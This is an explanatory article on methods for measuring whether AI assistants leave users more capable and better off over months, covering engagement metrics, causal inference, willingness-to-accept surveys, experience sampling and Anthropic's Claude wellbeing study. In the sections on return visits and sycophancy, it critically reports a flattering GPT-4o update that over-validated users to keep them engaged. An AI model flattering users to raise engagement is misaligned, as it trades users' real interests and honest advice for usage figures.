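# Measuring whether AI assistants leave their users more capable over months

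## What is being measured, and against what comparison

Many people now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every working day to get answers and advice, draft text and write code, so any effects on their skills or state of mind can build up over months. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research methods, uses the term "longitudinal effects" for impacts that grow, or only appear, with continued use. These effects are hard to measure because the easiest thing to count is how much people use the assistant, which doesn't show whether using it does them any good.

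### What a developer sees by default

A company that runs an assistant can calculate engagement metrics, which are counts of how much people use a product, from records its servers already keep. These include daily and weekly active users, session length and return visits. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* cites record-high daily and weekly user counts as evidence of the company's growth, though its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts return visits ahead of time spent. Users also press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before a release the company gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use.

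Developers also train their models on such preferences. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this practice rests on the large assumption that what a user prefers in the moment is a good proxy for what will benefit them over time.

Ana, an invented user, starts work in January as a junior data analyst, a job that includes writing database queries. At first she uses the assistant twice a week for ten minutes, mostly to ask what an error message means, and she can write a moderately hard query on her own in half an hour. By June she uses it for forty minutes every working day. She pastes in each request from her manager, copies out the result, and presses thumbs-up because the query works. Her active days and session length have risen, she has not missed a week, and her ratings are excellent. But when the service goes down one morning in June,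 she cannot finish the same kind of query by lunch.

The developer's numbers would be the same if Ana had spent those forty minutes having the assistant explain queries and check her attempts, and had become the best query writer in the office.

Ana is made up, but experiments have found the same pattern. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with AI help and then without it. Those who did better with help tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31 across 97 people). After a round played alone, the people who had had help also rated their own success higher than a comparison group did, though they had not reliably done better. Participants who thought aloud on at least 40% of their turns were more like the other Ana, and beat the comparison group once the help was gone. But they chose to think aloud, so they may have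 been the keener players.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) concludes that a social media feed's success in engaging people is not enough to establish that it serves their long-term interests. Companies rely on engagement partly because the alternatives are harder to measure. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI researchers in The Gradient, points out that time on a site is simple to record, while a sense of meaning or the quality of a friendship is not, especially from inside one app. Developers therefore use wellbeing measures less.

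### Wellbeing and capability

Wellbeing means how well a person's life is going, and there are three usual ways to measure it. OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), the guidelines that many national statistics offices follow, separates them:

- **Momentary feeling** (the technical word is affect) covers emotional states at a particular time, such as how anxious or cheerful someone felt yesterday.
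- **Life satisfaction** (life evaluation) is a person's considered judgment of their life as a whole, or of some part of it.
- **Functioning and purpose** (eudaimonia) covers whether people find what they do worthwhile, and whether they feel competent, autonomous and able to grow.

An assistant can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long experiment with chatbots tuned to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood, but the effect shrank from session to session, and longer-term wellbeing did not improve over the month. Asking people only how they felt after each chat would have missed the lack of longer-term benefit.

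Capability needs its own measures because feeling competent, which is part of wellbeing, is different from being competent. Assisted capability is what a person can do with the assistant, and unassisted capability is what the same person can do without it.

In *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, Salomon distinguished effects *with* a computer, meaning the better performance of person and machine together, from effects *of* a computer, meaning the lasting changes in the person after working with it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies this distinction to today's assistants and adds that improvements in unassisted performance should last over time and carry over to unfamiliar problems. Fan argues that usage records show tasks and outputs, but not whether the user has become better able to do the task alone.

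Better performance with AI help does not reliably predict whether unaided performance will rise or fall. Fan reviews trials in which AI help raised performance during practice but lowered it on a later test. Fan also reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, with most of the gain remaining a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) likewise found that some of the benefit remained once participants no longer had the AI, with no sign of harm, at least in the short run.

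### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose Ana takes a test of query writing, alone, at the end of June. The question is how her score compares with the score she would have had on the same day if she had spent those six months without the assistant. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the standard notation. Write *t* for the treatment (six months with the assistant), *c* for the control condition (six months without it) and *u* for the person. The effect of the assistant on that person is

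Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

where Y is the outcome, here the test score. Say Ana scores 40 out of 100, and would have scored 65 without the assistant, because a junior analyst who writes queries every day for half a year gets better at it. The effect is −25. But Ana lived through only one version of those months, and nobody will ever see the 65. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Better data collection does not remove it. An investigator has to fill in the missing number by assumption, or else stop asking about Ana and ask about averages.

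Comparing Ana with her earlier self treats her drop from 50 in January to 40 as an effect of −10. That is right only if she would have stayed at 50 without the assistant, an assumption Holland calls temporal stability. It is usually false for people who are learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults logic puzzles to solve alone, then a practice phase in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI, then more puzzles to solve alone. Everyone got faster. People with cheap hints gained 1.32 correct placements per minute between the two solo phases, which makes the hints look helpful in a before-and-after comparison. But people with no hints gained 1.95, so cheap hints went with a smaller improvement, though in a sample this size the gap is only weak evidence.

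A before-and-after comparison can also exaggerate harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a finding that doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI-assisted colonoscopy was introduced. Lost skill could explain the fall, but so could a different mix of patients or anything else that changed over the same period.

Giving the same person the assistant for one period, taking it away for the next, and comparing the two doesn't help either. That comparison is valid only if the first period has no effect on the second, so it assumes there is no lasting change in skill, which is what the study is meant to detect.

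Another shortcut is to compare heavy users with light ones. Ana's colleague Ben rarely uses the assistant and writes excellent queries. That may have kept him sharp, or he may already have been good and not needed it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) observes a similar problem with loneliness: when a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be turning to it because of the isolation, or both. Analysts can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or prior skill, but not for those they haven't.

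*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) studied the mental health assistant Ash by comparing users before and after four weeks, and by comparing users with more and fewer active days. Users reported better sleep, relationships and life satisfaction after four weeks, but people often seek help at a low point, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway. Those who were recovering may also have found it easier to keep coming back, which would skew the comparison by active days. The number of messages a user sent predicted none of the outcomes, so a finding about heavy use can depend on whether the analyst counts days or messages.

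Researchers can estimate an assistant's average effect by randomly assigning who gets it. The two groups will then be alike at the start, apart from chance differences, in skill, loneliness, motivation and everything else, measured or not, so researchers can use the average outcome in the group without the assistant to estimate how the other group would have done without it. They still can't tell how the assistant affected Ana in particular. An average effect of zero could mean that the assistant does nothing, or that it helps half its users and harms the other half equally.

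### How large an effect is, and who counts

Studies in this field use dozens of scales, so they often report effects in standard deviations (SD). An effect in SD units is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD, which is the typical spread of scores among people. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, summarized in the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, and those without help averaged about 67%. Shen and Tamkin report an effect of 0.74 SD, so the SD must have been around 23 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer from the AI group would land near the 23rd percentile of the other group.

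Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, report a much smaller effect. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 SD relative to the one-day group. On the same bell curve, that moves an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. An effect's size in SDs doesn't determine whether it matters. A small shift may matter a good deal if it occurs across hundreds of millions of people, while a large one on a quiz nobody needs to pass may not. The size in SDs also depends on who is in the study. The same 17-point gap would be only 0.5 SD in a group whose scores had a standard deviation of 34 points.

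Participants in randomized trials do not always follow their assignment. Of those who finished the study in Zhao and colleagues' two-week group, 81% fully complied; the rest used an assistant at some point. The people who did not comply are probably the ones who rely on the assistant most, so dropping them would make the two groups less alike and bring back the problem of comparing heavy users with light ones. Researchers usually avoid this by comparing everyone as assigned, whether or not they complied, which gives the intention-to-treat effect.

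It tends to understate the treatment's effect on those who take it. If the 19% who slipped got no benefit, the effect on the others would be about −0.10 divided by 0.81, or −0.12 SD. But a single message counted as a slip, so the true figure is probably between −0.10 and −0.12 SD.

### No assistant, or a different assistant

Holland argues that an effect is always relative to some alternative, and much confusion about AI assistants comes from leaving the alternative unstated. A study can compare an assistant with no assistant, or one version of an assistant with another. These two comparisons can give completely different answers, even within one experiment.

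Fan describes such a case, a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practiced with a plain GPT-4 tutor, some with a tutor built to give hints instead of solutions, and some with no AI. On a later exam without AI, the plain-tutor group scored 17% below the no-AI group, while the hint group showed no detectable deficit. If the hint group really did match the no-AI group, a developer comparing only the two tutors could truthfully report exam scores about 20% higher with hints, while a school deciding whether to buy the hint tutor would find no exam gain over practice without AI.

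Developers can act on a comparison between two versions of an assistant far more easily than on a comparison between having the assistant and not having it. They choose between versions at every release, they already have the tools to test them on small groups, and no customer has to lose the product. But the usefulness of such a test depends on which outcome it records. For example, the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 had done well in the company's tests.

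Withholding the assistant altogether is harder, and "no assistant" needs careful definition. A user blocked by one company can switch to a rival's product, and Zhao and colleagues had to block 36 web addresses to keep participants off AI services in general. Some of their participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have put to an AI, so the measured effect of the assistant is partly the effect of not asking those people. Still, parents, schools, employers and regulators mostly want to know about this comparison, and so would Ana. Comparing versions of an assistant can't tell them, because the best version may still leave people worse off than having no assistant.

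Researchers and companies have five main ways to measure these quantities: inferring them from usage data; asking users, through surveys or experience sampling (short, repeated questions during daily life); testing users without the assistant; withholding the assistant from randomly chosen people; and judging the assistant's own behavior from conversations. Supporters of these methods disagree about which abilities should count, whether effects over weeks can stand in for effects over months, whether any measure stays accurate once developers optimize for it, and how much loss of privacy the measurement justifies.

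## The case for usage, retention and willingness to pay

Developers who infer benefit from usage data rely on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that what people choose, when they could easily choose something else, is good evidence of what they value. Ana's record looks bad only to someone who assumes that a data analyst ought to write queries unaided, and Ana may disagree. She may feel about query writing the way most adults feel about long division, and may have spent the hours she saved learning how the business works. Unlike the developer, she knows what her job demands and how much an occasional outage disrupts her work. A company that redesigned its assistant to make her practice would be overruling an adult about her own working life, and could easily be wrong.

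Repeated choices are better evidence than single ones. An impressive demonstration can persuade someone to try an assistant once, but a user returning for the fiftieth time has seen the results of the previous forty-nine visits and could easily have switched to a free rival.

Usage data is also cheap to collect and covers every user, including the many who would never answer a survey or sit a test. It is hard to fake, and server logs don't depend on what people say about their AI use. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites research on people under-reporting that use because of how it looks.

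### Time spent and return visits

Return visits fit this argument better than time spent. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". This makes sense because a person who understands her lab results after two minutes is better off than one who needs twenty, and an agent can book an appointment while the user is elsewhere. But the company also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

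OpenAI has since gone further on time spent. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January as OpenAI prepared to introduce advertising, states: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The post also ranks user trust and experience above revenue. It does not promise to avoid optimizing for return visits. The publication *Communicate* reported doubts about how long the advertising principles would last, including a warning about commercial incentives from Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher.

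Relying on return visits had already misled OpenAI once. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI gave several candidate versions to some of its users, who preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going, but OpenAI went with the metrics and released it to everyone. That October, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

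OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The company presents this as part of a picture of how AI benefits people. But the count of tasks is cumulative, so it can't fall, even if someone tries many kinds of task once and then returns to a few. More messages could mean that people are solving more problems, making more attempts at each one, or handing over work they used to do themselves.

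OpenAI presents low usage among teenagers as good news. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports the company's figures that teens average less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager paused or left within five minutes. The reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Many people would be about to stop by then anyway, so to measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would need to compare these teens with similar ones who never saw it.

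It may be right to welcome more messages from adults and fewer minutes from teenagers, but the judgment about what is good for each group does not come from the usage data.

### What people would need to be paid

Most people pay nothing for an assistant, so its price is a poor measure of its value. Economists therefore ask how much someone would have to be paid to give it up, which they call willingness to accept. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about 2,000 American users of generative AI whether they would go without all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. Each person saw only one sum, so nobody had to come up with a figure. Plotting the share of people who refused each sum gives a demand curve.

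The median user would accept about $11, while the average, measured as the area under the curve up to $500, was $124.50. Multiplying that average by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. An update in Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

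The typical user would give up every AI assistant for a month for roughly the price of lunch, but a minority value these tools very highly, which pulls the average far above the median. About 12% of respondents turned down even $500. If each of them is counted at exactly $500, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average.

No one in this survey gave anything up, and people often misjudge what they would do. *PRISM-X* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using real stakes, though it measures willingness to pay instead. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then chose one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least its cost got access at that price. A bid could not change the price, so participants did best to bid what the subscription was worth to them, since any other bid risked missing a good deal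 or overpaying. Deactivation experiments also involve a real sacrifice, because they pay people to stop using a product.

### When people choose what they would rather not

Revealed preference can mislead when a person's choices conflict. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) illustrates this with a bowl of chips. On reflection, a guest wants only a few chips or none, but in the moment the guest keeps eating them. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will conclude that the guest wants more. A platform that judges by clicks and time spent can make the same mistake, even if its only aim is to make users happy. The paper treats the reflective preference as the person's real one. A defender of usage data could dispute that, since people also make resolutions they don't much care about.

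Social media, an earlier technology, provides good evidence of such conflicts. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with around 2,000 American adults, whose phone use they recorded through an app. Some participants could set daily limits on particular apps, which took effect the next day. They got no reward for doing so, yet 89% used the feature, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, relative to the control group. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they were content with all the time they spent online.

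The experimenters also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's, which suggests that much of the earlier use had been habit. Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and attribute 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day on average, to self-control problems. Self-control problems accounted for under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

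These results weaken the case for usage less than they seem to. People can use a product more than they want and still get a lot from it, and Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that single platforms are worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to American consumers. A habit can also reflect learning that benefits the user. Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features, which people would happily choose in advance, from addictive features, which people use in the moment but would rather not have, though both raise time spent.

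The 31% figure shouldn't be applied to assistants, because it comes from volunteers using the social media of 2020. Unlike an endless feed, a request for a spreadsheet formula has a natural end, though a long evening with a companion chatbot may not. The method is more transferable. A developer could let users set a usage limit a day in advance, then record who does and how far their use falls. This also addresses the worry about paternalism, because users decide for themselves how much is too much.

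The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes something similar for social media feeds. It wants platforms to rely first on the preferences users state through controls and settings. Because only a fraction of people use these, platforms can also look at which accounts people choose to follow, survey a sample of users, or use the survey answers to predict what everyone else would say. Outsiders would check the results by surveying users about regret and loss of self-control. If meaningful numbers of users report either, the design is failing them, regardless of engagement metrics.

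An assistant's developer could adopt this check now. If active days rose after an update and regret did not, the company would have better grounds for believing that people wanted the extra use. Regret surveys can detect unwanted use, but they will miss much of the skill that people lose without realizing it. Ana was pleased with her assistant until the morning it went down, and the participants who played a game with AI help and then overestimated their unaided success would have had little to regret either.

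### Growing ability and growing dependence

Even a person with perfect self-control, answering honestly and with real money at stake, can give a misleading valuation. Suppose Ana uses an assistant. The payment she needs to go without it for a month is roughly the value to her of a month with it, minus the value of a month without it. In January those values are $1,000 and $950, because she manages well enough alone, so she would accept $50. By June a month with the assistant is still worth $1,000, but her own skill has slipped and a month without it is worth only $700, so she needs $300. Her valuation has risen sixfold because she lost skill, and an economist adding up valuations would record that loss as a gain in consumer surplus.

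By June, a month with the assistant might be worth $1,100 to the other Ana, who used it to learn, and a month without it might be worth $1,080. She is better off in both cases, and she would give up a month of the assistant for $20.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list digital addiction and the "loss or gain of expertise" among the effects their estimate leaves out. They also found that how often someone uses AI is the strongest predictor of how much money they would want for giving it up. This is consistent with people having found many good uses for AI, but also with their having forgotten how to manage without it.

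Retention has the same defect. People may keep using an assistant because they are taking on harder problems or because they can no longer do the easy ones themselves. A student who stops in her fifth month may have learned what she came for, or she may have given up. She may also have switched to a competitor, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues' respondents used 2.6 AI products on average and each company has only its own logs. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, where an employer may decide whether they keep using it.

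Defenders of usage data can reply that dependence is not harm. People depend on calculators and washing machines, and few of them want the old skills back. The defenders are right that a fall in unassisted capability is not enough to show that someone is worse off. But the revealed-preference argument works only if Ana knowingly traded some of her unassisted capability for the assistant's help, and her usage would look the same if she had never realized she was making that trade.

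### What usage data can still do

Usage data is much better at showing that something has changed than whether the change is good. If daily returns jump within a week of an update, the likely cause is the assistant's new behavior, since people's needs are unlikely to have changed that fast. The sensible response is to read a sample of conversations and survey some users before calling the update a success. OpenAI had such a signal in April 2025 and treated it as a reason to release. A sudden fall, especially in one language or age group, deserves the same attention because the assistant may have stopped working for those people.

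Logs can also identify individual heavy users who don't show up in an average. If a million teenagers average under 15 minutes a day but 2% of them chat for more than three hours at a stretch, that is 20,000 people. Some of them may be revising for an exam, but a break reminder would barely interrupt them, since they could dismiss it with one click.

Slow changes are harder to catch this way. Ana's use grew gradually over six months, so an alarm set for abrupt changes would not have gone off. Her developer could still have used the logs to find people whose use had climbed steadily, and invited some of them to try a query without the assistant.

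## Asking users: surveys and experience sampling

Server logs show that Ana used her assistant for forty minutes on Tuesday, but only Ana can report whether she went home pleased with her work or uneasy about how little of it was hers. Life satisfaction is a person's own judgment of how their life is going, so if Ana says on reflection that hers is going badly, the assistant's developer can't correct her by pointing to how many days she used it.

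Users also raise concerns that nobody thought to log. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, interviewed its users with an AI interviewer. A lawyer in Israel who saves time by reviewing contracts with AI asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" Usage data alone would probably suggest that this lawyer was satisfied.

A single survey can't show whether AI use came before the outcome it is linked to. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 100,000 young adults, in which those who asked AI about their health had 52% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety. (If 30 in 100 of the others screened positive, about 39 in 100 of the askers would.) The university says this doesn't show that AI causes anxiety, and anxious people have more reason to look up symptoms.

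Surveys also rely on memory. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff what percentage of their work had involved AI tools twelve months earlier, with answers in twenty-point bands. Few people remember such a figure, so many will estimate it from their current use and a general sense that they used to use AI less.

### How experience sampling works

Experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, avoids most of the memory problem by repeatedly asking people about the present as they go about their lives. A study of Ana and her colleagues might run for two weeks.

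The investigator first decides when participants' phones will prompt them. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* distinguishes time-based prompts, which arrive on a schedule or at random moments within a set window, from event-based ones, such as a questionnaire that a smoker opens at every cigarette. A developer could trigger a questionnaire whenever a conversation ends. But if every questionnaire follows a conversation, the study will collect no data about the hours people spend away from the assistant, and the heaviest users will supply most of the answers. Random prompts cover the hours people spend away from the assistant as well as the hours they spend using it.

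At each prompt, participants answer a few short questions, such as "How capable do you feel right now, from 1 to 5?", "Are you with anyone?" and "Have you used AI in the past hour?" Answering should take well under a minute, because participants will answer the same questions again that afternoon.

After two weeks the investigator has a stack of answers from each person and fits a model that splits every answer into three parts:

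y_it = μ + b_i + w_it

Here μ is the average over everyone, b_i is how far person *i* usually sits above or below it, and w_it is how far that person is from their own usual level at moment *t*. The split matters because a relationship found between people can be reversed within one person. Suppose Ana uses the assistant for forty minutes a day and usually rates her capability at 3, while Ben uses it for five and usually rates his at 4. Comparing the two, more use goes with feeling less capable. Yet Ana may rate herself 3.4 on days when she uses it more than usual and 2.6 on days when she uses it less. An analyst who pools all the answers gets a blend of these two relationships, so the model includes each person's average use and each day's departure from that average as separate predictors.

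Comparing Ana only with herself controls for everything about her that stays the same, such as her training and temperament, which would distort a comparison with Ben. It doesn't control for what changes from day to day. For example, an easy task could make her both more eager to use the assistant and more confident. Random assignment addresses this problem, and Zhao and colleagues asked daily questions during their deactivation experiment.

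### More prompts or more people

Suppose the two parts of the model vary equally, so that b_i and w_it each have a variance of 0.5. One answer from one person then has a variance of 1.0. If an investigator averages *n* answers from the same person, the momentary ups and downs partly cancel but the person's usual level does not, and the variance of the average is

0.5 + 0.5/n

This is 0.6 with five prompts and about 0.54 with fourteen. It never falls below 0.5, however many prompts the investigator sends.

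In a study comparing 300 people who have an assistant with 300 who don't, one prompt per person gives a standard error (typical chance error) of 0.082 for the difference between the groups. Fourteen prompts per person reduce it to 0.060. Doubling the prompts to 28 reduces it only to 0.059, while keeping 14 prompts and doubling each group to 600 people reduces it to 0.042. With a standard error of 0.060, the study could easily miss an effect of 0.10, which is about the size of the drop in loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial. With 0.042, it would probably detect it.

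This arithmetic assumes that each answer is independent of the others. A bad mood at ten o'clock often lasts until eleven, so fourteen prompts in two days provide less information than fourteen spread over two weeks. The arithmetic also applies to comparisons of levels between groups. An investigator who instead wants to know how each person has changed since January can subtract January's average from June's, which removes the person's usual level. Extra prompts then keep improving precision for longer, until most of the remaining variation comes from real differences in how much people changed.

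### Missed prompts and changed behavior

People ignore many experience-sampling prompts. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* covers 626 adults in four European countries who received about eleven prompts a day for nine days and answered 63% of them. Some prompts came at random, and others came when a fitness tracker detected a long spell of sitting or a few minutes of walking. Participants were less likely to answer the random prompts, and less likely to answer at weekends. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Parental Well-Being and Time Use* cites reviews with higher average response rates, 72% and 83%, and notes that rates tend to fall as prompts become more frequent.

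Missed prompts reduce precision very little. If Ana answers nine prompts out of fourteen, the variance of her average rises from 0.54 to about 0.56. But if she ignores her phone whenever work is going badly, her two weeks will look calmer than they were, and sending more prompts won't correct this bias.

Answering few prompts early on can also be a sign that someone will drop out of a study. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, people who later missed the one-month follow-up had answered 54% of their prompts, compared with 76% for those who completed it. An investigator who notices a low response rate in the first week still has time to send fewer prompts or offer more money. Symptoms of anxiety and depression did not predict how many prompts people answered, which eases the worry that people with more symptoms would be underrepresented in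 the data.

The other drawback is reactivity: the questions change the person. If Ana has to report several times a day whether she opened the assistant out of habit, she may start to notice when she does. The same study found no significant change in people's smartphone time after the prompts, but its questions were about mood and company, and questions about AI habits might affect those habits more. An investigator can check for reactivity by choosing some participants at random to answer only at the start and the end.

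### Anthropic's study of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) used long surveys instead of frequent prompts. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. Participants rated statements about their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge (how well they know their own views and the reasons for them) and relationships. Anthropic also had its AI interviewer question participants, and it matched the survey answers to 28 days of usage logs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026).

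The main results below come from 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the 47-page report. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Rated positively in March | Correlation with intentional use | Change by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 70% | 0.17 | Not significant |
| Capability | 92% | 0.21 | 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
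| Self-knowledge | 85% | 0.36 | Not significant |
| Relationships | 60% | 0.29 | Not significant |

The amount people used Claude.ai, the ordinary chat product, had almost no relationship with any of the four, whether Anthropic measured use by minutes, active days, number of conversations or how long people had been users. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not score significantly lower either, though those groups were small. Among 610 users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, those who spent more time with it were slightly more satisfied with life and rated their capability slightly higher. Income could explain some of that, since people who earn more may be able to afford heavy use more easily and also be happier with their lives.

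Intentional use mattered more. *用了 AI 之后，我变得不幸福了* (Zhang, 2026) lists the four statements Anthropic used to measure it: using AI is an active choice, the person sometimes opens it from habit with no clear need, they can control how often and how much they use it, and they could easily go a day without it. Most people seemed to use AI intentionally. About 86% called their use an active choice and 69% thought they could easily skip a day, but 38% said they opened AI out of habit. Average scores rose with age, from 3.54 out of 5 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 4.50 among those 65 and over. The overall score did not change significantly by September, but agreement with the statements about control and active choice fell.

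These correlations are modest. Even with the largest, 0.36, intentional use accounts for only about 13% of the differences in self-knowledge. Some of that may come from the wording, since people who say they know their own minds will tend to say they decide when to use AI. Wellbeing could also affect how people use AI, rather than the reverse. Anthropic suggests that people who feel cut off from others may reach for AI without thinking when they could have asked a friend.

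Capability was the only one of the four measures to fall significantly, and its drop of 0.09 was small. If the score is a plain average of its four questions, that drop is equivalent to about one person in three lowering one answer by one point. Among 18- to 24-year-olds the drop was 0.27, equivalent to roughly every person lowering one answer by one point. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the decline.

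### Skills gained, handed over and lost

Anthropic interviewed 535 of the users about their skills and identified 1,221 mentions of particular skills in their answers. Of those interviewed, 61% described improving a skill they already had, 44% gaining a new one, 29% handing one over to AI, and 15% partly losing one. Many people were in more than one of these groups.

Among people aged 18 to 24, 25% described at least one loss, compared with 7% of those 45 and over. Besides coding and writing, people mentioned losses in independent thinking, close reading and memory. The tasks they had handed to AI were mostly writing code, searching for information, and drafting and editing text.

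Respondents reported both gaining and losing the same skill. In 125 mentions of writing code line by line, they described it as newly gained in 31%, handed over in 32% and declining in 17%. Anthropic guesses that beginners can now program at all, while experienced programmers practice less and spend the time on other work. An average over both groups would hide what happened in each.

The most useful figures for unassisted capability are estimates of how many gains depend on AI. Judging from people's descriptions, Anthropic classed 69% of the mentions of new skills as dependent on AI, but only 39% of the mentions of improved skills. The difference is plausible. Someone who has never programmed and now builds whole apps with Claude has gained something real, but it is mostly assisted capability. An analyst who has become better at breaking down problems can probably still do so without AI.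 However, nobody tested either of them, and some of the 29% who had handed over a skill may have since lost it without knowing.

### What the study leaves open

Everyone in the study used Claude. According to a summary in 虎嗅网, their life satisfaction was about the same as the public's in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. This is weak reassurance. The sample consisted of paying users, according to 凤凰网, and people who can afford a subscription might be expected to score higher than average.

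The lack of non-users also limits what the stable scores can show. In a further 578 interviews about relationships, 7% of people described turning to AI where they would once have asked someone for help, yet ratings of relationships held steady from March to September. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell when people gave up AI. Both results can be right if AI had already replaced some of people's time with others by March and they kept using it, since their ratings would then stay level but lower than they might otherwise have been.

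The timing is another difficulty, because many young people start a course or a first job in September and feel less capable for a while. If Anthropic had also surveyed 18- to 24-year-olds who don't use AI, and their ratings had fallen by 0.20 over the same months, AI could account for only the remaining 0.07 of the 0.27 drop. Zhang reports that the company plans to study young people who don't use Claude, and the best reason to do so is to make this kind of comparison.

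Attrition is another problem, since only 28% of the March group answered in September. The drop from 4.21 to 4.12 compares the same 624 people at both dates, so it wasn't caused by people leaving the survey, but it may not hold for the rest of the group. If the 1,568 who didn't reply had risen by an average of 0.04 points, average capability across the whole March group would not have changed.

The usage result is also incomplete, because Claude's logs don't include people's use of other companies' assistants. Anthropic notes that the overall figures may hide opposite effects on different people.

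The company wrote its own questions, and answers within each scale agreed only moderately with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect), so roughly a third of the variation in scores may be noise. That much noise would make a true correlation of 0.30 appear as about 0.24, which is too small a reduction to explain the result on usage. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports criticism from Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, who thought the company could fairly easily have used validated measures. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed to the company's conflict of interest but said the findings fitted what he had seen.

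### Can people rate their own capability?

The capability score, the only one that fell, would be hard to interpret even with a perfect sample and a proper comparison group. Its four statements were about taking on bigger challenges than a year ago, continually building new skills and knowledge, being confident in the quality of one's work, and being good at working with others. The largest fall, 0.12 points, was on building new skills and knowledge. Someone who learned a lot last year and less this year should lower that answer, even if she is more able than ever. Anthropic interprets the result similarly, as people feeling that they are improving more slowly. The next largest fall, 0.10 points, was on working with others, which is weak evidence of what anyone can do alone.

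People's standards can shift too. In January, Ana rates the quality of her queries a 4 because she is about as good as the other juniors. By June she has seen hundreds of the assistant's queries, and her own work looks like a 3 in comparison. Her rating would fall even if her skill hadn't changed. An investigator can test for this by also having people rate a fixed description, such as an analyst who can join three tables unaided but gets stuck on anything harder. If Ana gives that analyst a 4 in January and a 3 in June, her standard has moved, and the fall in her own rating isn't evidence that she lost skill.

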